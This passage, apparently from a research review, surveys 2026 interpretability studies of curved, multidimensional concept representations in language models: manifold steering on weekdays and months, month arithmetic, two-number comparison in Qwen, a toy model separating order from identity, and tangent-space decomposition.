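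The evidence from trained networks comes from vision models. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, Fel and colleagues found that neurons known for detecting curved lines all read from one continuous manifold. In the image model DINOv3, the concepts that the blocks recovered typically had two to four dimensions. The new concepts found there include lighting and shadows, and most are also continuous variables, even though the method does not require any order. One block is a partial exception because it has different regions for the nose and eyes of a rabbit's face, which have a spatial arrangement but are not values on a scale.

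### What share of concepts is multidimensional

None of these papers estimates what share of a language model's concepts is multidimensional. The figure of two to four dimensions comes closest, but it applies to a vision model and to a method that starts by giving every concept a block with several dimensions. The 2024 search found a handful of clear cases, but its clustering could miss curves, so that count is not an estimate either.

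Counting SAE features would give a misleading estimate of how common curved representations are. Suppose that 50 features tile one curve and another 50 each represent a separate concept. Half of the features then belong to a curve, even though only one of the 51 concepts is represented by one. Dilution makes this worse, because one manifold can take up many redundant features, and some of them may also help represent other concepts.

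The Ising search could provide a first estimate if researchers drew groups from it at random and classified each as continuous, ordinal, periodic, nominal or hierarchical, without seeing a plot of its shape. They would also need to count the groups that nobody could interpret, and repeat the search on activity records shuffled to remove the links between features. The new group for scientific uncertainty shows that a search can find a graded concept nobody had listed, but without such a count, researchers can't tell how many ungraded concepts it passed over.

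## May to November 2026: whether models use the curves they show

Finding a curve in a model's activations does not show that the model computes with it. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku's attention heads transform the curve of character counts to compare it with the line width. Other curves may only reflect how words occur together, and later layers may use only one direction from them. Studies from May to November 2026 tried to distinguish these cases, mostly with numbers and calendar terms, because their correct order is known.

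### Steering along a fitted curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as which day comes four days after Monday. The answers were weekdays or months, which form cycles, or letters or ages, which form sequences with two ends.

They took activations from layer 28 of 32, reduced them to 64 dimensions with PCA, and averaged them over all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve, through these averages.

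The researchers fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other tokens together. They took the square root of each probability, which turns a standard measure of the difference between two distributions into a straight-line distance. The outputs for weekdays also formed a loop, because the model assigns most of its remaining probability to the neighbouring days.

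To compare two ways of steering, they moved the activation in 50 steps from one answer's average to another's, either along the curve or in a straight line. At each step they measured how far the output *p* was from the nearest point *q* on the output curve, using

−log Σ √(*pᵢqᵢ*),

which is zero if the two are identical. If the model normally gave all its probability to a single day, an output split evenly between Monday and Thursday would be at a distance of 0.35. The last two columns of the table add up these distances along the path, so lower is more natural. The first two show how well distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve.

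| Answers | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight | Departure from natural outputs, along the curve | Departure from natural outputs, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Following the curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to natural ones than following the straight line did, and the advantage was about as large for letters and ages as for the two cycles. Probability moved through the answers in order along the curve but jumped between answers that are not neighbours along the straight line. Near the midpoint of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any answer.

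The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the activation curve fairly closely for weekdays, months and letters (R² of 0.75 to 0.78) and less closely for ages (0.47). Straight lines had R² values of 0.23 to 0.42.

This is the comparison with a straight path that earlier steering of hues and release dates lacked. It shows that steering the model in a straight line between two distant answers does not take it through the answers in between. But the design of the test partly guarantees this result. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the model should answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" however the days are arranged. The straight line misses those averages. A fairer control would join the same averages with straight segments.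 If that path worked as well as the smooth curve, the order of the averages would explain the result, and the curvature between them would not matter.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) ran the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the same model and found little difference between the curved and straight paths. On weekdays, the curve scored 0.1011 and the straight line 0.1014. The curve did slightly better on letters and slightly worse on months and ages. Neither path steered the model reliably. Both end at the same point, where the intended weekday was the top prediction for only 29 percent of pairs and the intended letter for 42 percent, so the shape of the path cannot explain these low rates.

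Oozeer and colleagues blame the restriction to 64 dimensions, which leaves the rest of the activation as it was for the original question. This does not explain why their results differ from those of Wurgaft and colleagues, who also fitted their curves in 64 dimensions. The method Oozeer and colleagues propose learns a path through all 4,096 dimensions, and it produced much more natural outputs on weekdays and months but less natural ones on letters and ages. They did not test a straight line through the same space, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the path rather than from using all the dimensions.

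### A circle that appears after the calculation

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August by adding 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month, and then converting 14 into February. It does not rotate August halfway around the circle of months, which would give the same answer.

They searched for small subspaces where swapping the contents between two prompts changes the answer predictably. The sum appears at the last token of the question, in layer 18. When the researchers copied it from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it answers such questions without intervention. Copying from the months question into an addition problem produced 14 or 114 in more than 60 percent of cases. At this stage the model also represents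 9 and 21 differently, although both lead to September, so it does not yet represent the sum on a circle of 12.

A circle of months is present at the word "August" in most layers. At the last token, however, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The manifold steering experiment intervened in layer 28, so it changed an answer that the model had already calculated. It shows how the model turns a late activation into the name of a month or a day, not how it calculates which one to name.

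The model still calculates with a curved representation, but not the one that a plot of the months would show. Numbers in layer 18 lie on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a position. Changing positions on these circles altered the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, although the researchers had to make the changes ten times larger than their natural size.

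### Comparing two numbers along straight directions

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts that ask for the maximum of two two-digit numbers. This task doesn't require scores that peak when one number is slightly below the other, as Haiku's boundary heads need to detect when one count is just below another.

In a PCA plot of layer 13, the numbers lie on a curve, but their size also varies along a single direction, u. An attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the second number's token, where it lies along another direction, v₁. The second number's size lies along v₂, which is nearly perpendicular to v₁. The relevant part of the activation is then

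v₁*f*₁(*y*₁) + v₂*f*₂(*y*₂),

where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the numbers and each *f* grows roughly with the logarithm of its number. Every pair is therefore a point in a plane, and a straight line separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from the rest. Six neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and six in layer 15 combine these partial results into one answer, which the model stores along a single direction.

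To test the account, the researchers took the model's activations for a pair such as 3 and 10 and replaced one part with the same part from 60 and 10. If that part controls the comparison, the model should now treat the first number as larger and answer "3". The table gives the share of cases in which the first digit of the answer changed as predicted.

| Part replaced | First number differs | Second number differs |
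|---|---|---|
| Direction u, at the first number | 0.94 | Not tested |
| Direction v₁, in the head's output | 0.46 | 0 |
| Direction v₂ | 0 | 0.79 |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂ | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Whole activation after layer 14 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Each of these directions affects only its own number, and patching the plane works almost as well as patching the entire activation. The patches move activations off the curve because they change only one or two coordinates, but they still work. An intervention therefore does not always have to follow the curve to have a predictable effect.

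The researchers found u by optimising for exactly this effect, and such a search can return a direction that the model doesn't normally use. A search from a second starting point found almost the same direction, and the attention head and the neurons provide separate evidence for the mechanism. But replacing the whole activation at the first number's token changed the first digit as predicted in only 7 percent of cases. That replacement changes the component along u by the same amount, so replacing the rest of the activation must counteract the effect, either because the rest also affects the comparison or because replacing it disturbs the later step in which the model retrieves the number. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues claim only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, not that the model needs them.

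### One manifold, two functions

Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) suggest in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* that different parts of the same curve can serve different operations. They trained a very small model to read sequences of 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and output the largest so far after each number. The model represents each number *i* as a vector E*ᵢ*, and its single attention layer compares numbers by the inner products of these vectors. It then outputs the number *j* whose output vector U*ⱼ* has the largest inner product with the vector retrieved by attention.

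The attention layer has to select the largest number. For given margins between neighbouring numbers, the solution with the shortest vectors puts every number on a single ray, E*ᵢ* = *aᵢ*p, with *aᵢ* growing with the number. However, the score for each output *j* is then *aᵢ*(p·U*ⱼ*). Because *aᵢ* scales all the scores equally, the same *j* always scores highest, and the model can't output the number it has selected.

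The model therefore needs at least one more dimension, but it doesn't need a curve. Suppose E*ᵢ* = (*aᵢ*, 1) and U*ⱼ* = (2*aⱼ*, −*aⱼ*²). The score is

2*aᵢaⱼ* − *aⱼ*² = *aᵢ*² − (*aᵢ* − *aⱼ*)²,

which is highest when *j* = *i*. These vectors lie on a straight line that misses the origin.

The trained model still learned a curve. Its first principal component accounts for 70 percent of the variance and puts the numbers in almost perfect order, while the remaining components trace a swirl. The researchers swapped the first component and the remainder separately. Suppose a sequence contains 300, then 500, and they replace part of the vector for 300 with the same part of the vector for 700. If they replace the first component, the model should keep selecting the altered token even after 500 appears, but still call it "300". If they replace the remainder, the model should call the token "700" but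 stop selecting it once 500 appears.

| Part replaced | Order transferred | Identity transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Straight component | 40% | Under 1% |
| Remainder | Under 3% | 92% |
| Whole vector | Nearly all | Nearly all |

The straight component transfers order at only 40 percent of positions, mainly because attention is spread over several tokens when their values are close. In a second test, the researchers replaced a new maximum with a decoy slightly smaller than the previous maximum, then gave the decoy the straight component of the number it had replaced. The model selected the decoy and output the decoy's own value in 87 percent of cases.

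This could explain how both earlier results hold for the same curve. Qwen's comparison depends on order, so a patch along one direction is enough to change it. The manifold steering tasks require the model to name a particular value, so a path that leaves the region for that value can spoil the output. However, the small model also shows that naming a value does not require curvature. Its curve persisted even with a different readout that could have worked with a single ray. The shape may instead come from similarities that depend mainly on the distance between numbers, as in Karkada and colleagues' theory.

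The small model does not show how common this division is. It has one attention layer with fixed query, key and value matrices, no MLP and no residual connection, and it learned a single task that requires exactly these two operations. The division also depends on the design. When Hindupur, Fel and Ba based attention on the distance between vectors, the dominant order direction disappeared, and the model still reached 96 percent accuracy. Qwen's behaviour fits the division in one respect, since patching u changes which number the model selects without changing its digits. But once Qwen has identified the larger number, it could copy the digits from the prompt, so they may not come from the rest of the curve.

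### Decodable and used

In the small model, the direction found by a probe also differs greatly from the one the model uses. A linear probe recovered the numbers from their vectors with an R² of 0.981, but the cosine similarity between its direction and the order direction was only 0.216, an angle of about 78 degrees. A probe uses whatever helps it predict the value, including parts of the swirl that attention barely uses for comparison. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a case like the parabola, in which the mean of a model's output distribution can be decoded locally from a substantially curved representation.

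Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, tried to separate the straight and curved parts of a model's representations without choosing a concept first. At each activation, they estimated the tangent space, the flat space that best fits the manifold near that point. A feature that varies only in strength along a ray points within its own tangent space, whereas a point on a circle around the origin points at right angles to its tangent. Projecting an activation onto the tangent space should keep the first kind of feature and remove the second. In a small network trained on two tasks, this projection preserved performance on the linear task and reduced performance on addition on a circle to chance.

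In larger models, they measured how well a linear readout of each part revealed task-relevant words. In Qwen2.5-7B, the tangent part did at least as well as the full activation on all six sets of tests. For intermediate results in arithmetic, the curved part did better than the full activation in OLMo-2-7B. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing either part made the readout worse. The importance of the curved part therefore seems to differ between models, even on similar problems.

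These results measure a readout, not the models' answers, so they show where information is easier to decode. The split also doesn't exactly match the distinction between one-dimensional and multidimensional representations. For example, Engels and colleagues' multidimensional weekday cones consist of rays, so the method would in principle count them as linear.

### Colour, place and emotion

The question for the concepts in earlier sections is which part of the representation each operation uses. The same surface could support tasks with very different requirements.

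| Concept | One direction could be enough | More than one direction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Which of two colours is lighter? | Which hue is opposite this one? |
| Place | Which of two cities is farther north? | Which city is nearest to this one? |
| Emotion | How intense is the feeling? | Is it closer to serenity or excitement? |

Steering hue in Llama, like the manifold steering experiment, is evidence about naming. The model's answer about which of two colours is lighter could depend on one direction through the same paraboloid, even if naming depends on the whole paraboloid.

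Gurnee and Tegmark's probes recovered latitude well, but the direction they found may not be the one a model uses to decide which city is farther north. Researchers could test this by patching only that direction between two cities, as in the Qwen study, and checking whether the model changes its comparison while still naming the correct country for each city.

Steering along straight directions gives good control over emotion. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) steered a model along 12 evenly spaced directions in a plane of valence and arousal. Steering along the arousal axis raised or lowered the intensity of the text almost steadily, with little effect on valence. Steering valence in either direction also raised arousal, which matches the V-shaped relation between the two in human ratings. Like the patches along u in Qwen, these experiments do not test whether the representation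 is curved.

A stronger test would use two tasks for the same concept, one that depends on order and one that depends on the exact value, and patch the straight component and the curved remainder separately in each. If patching the remainder affected only the second task, the model would be using the curve only for that task. If it affected neither, the curve might play no part in the model's answers, even though it appears in plots.
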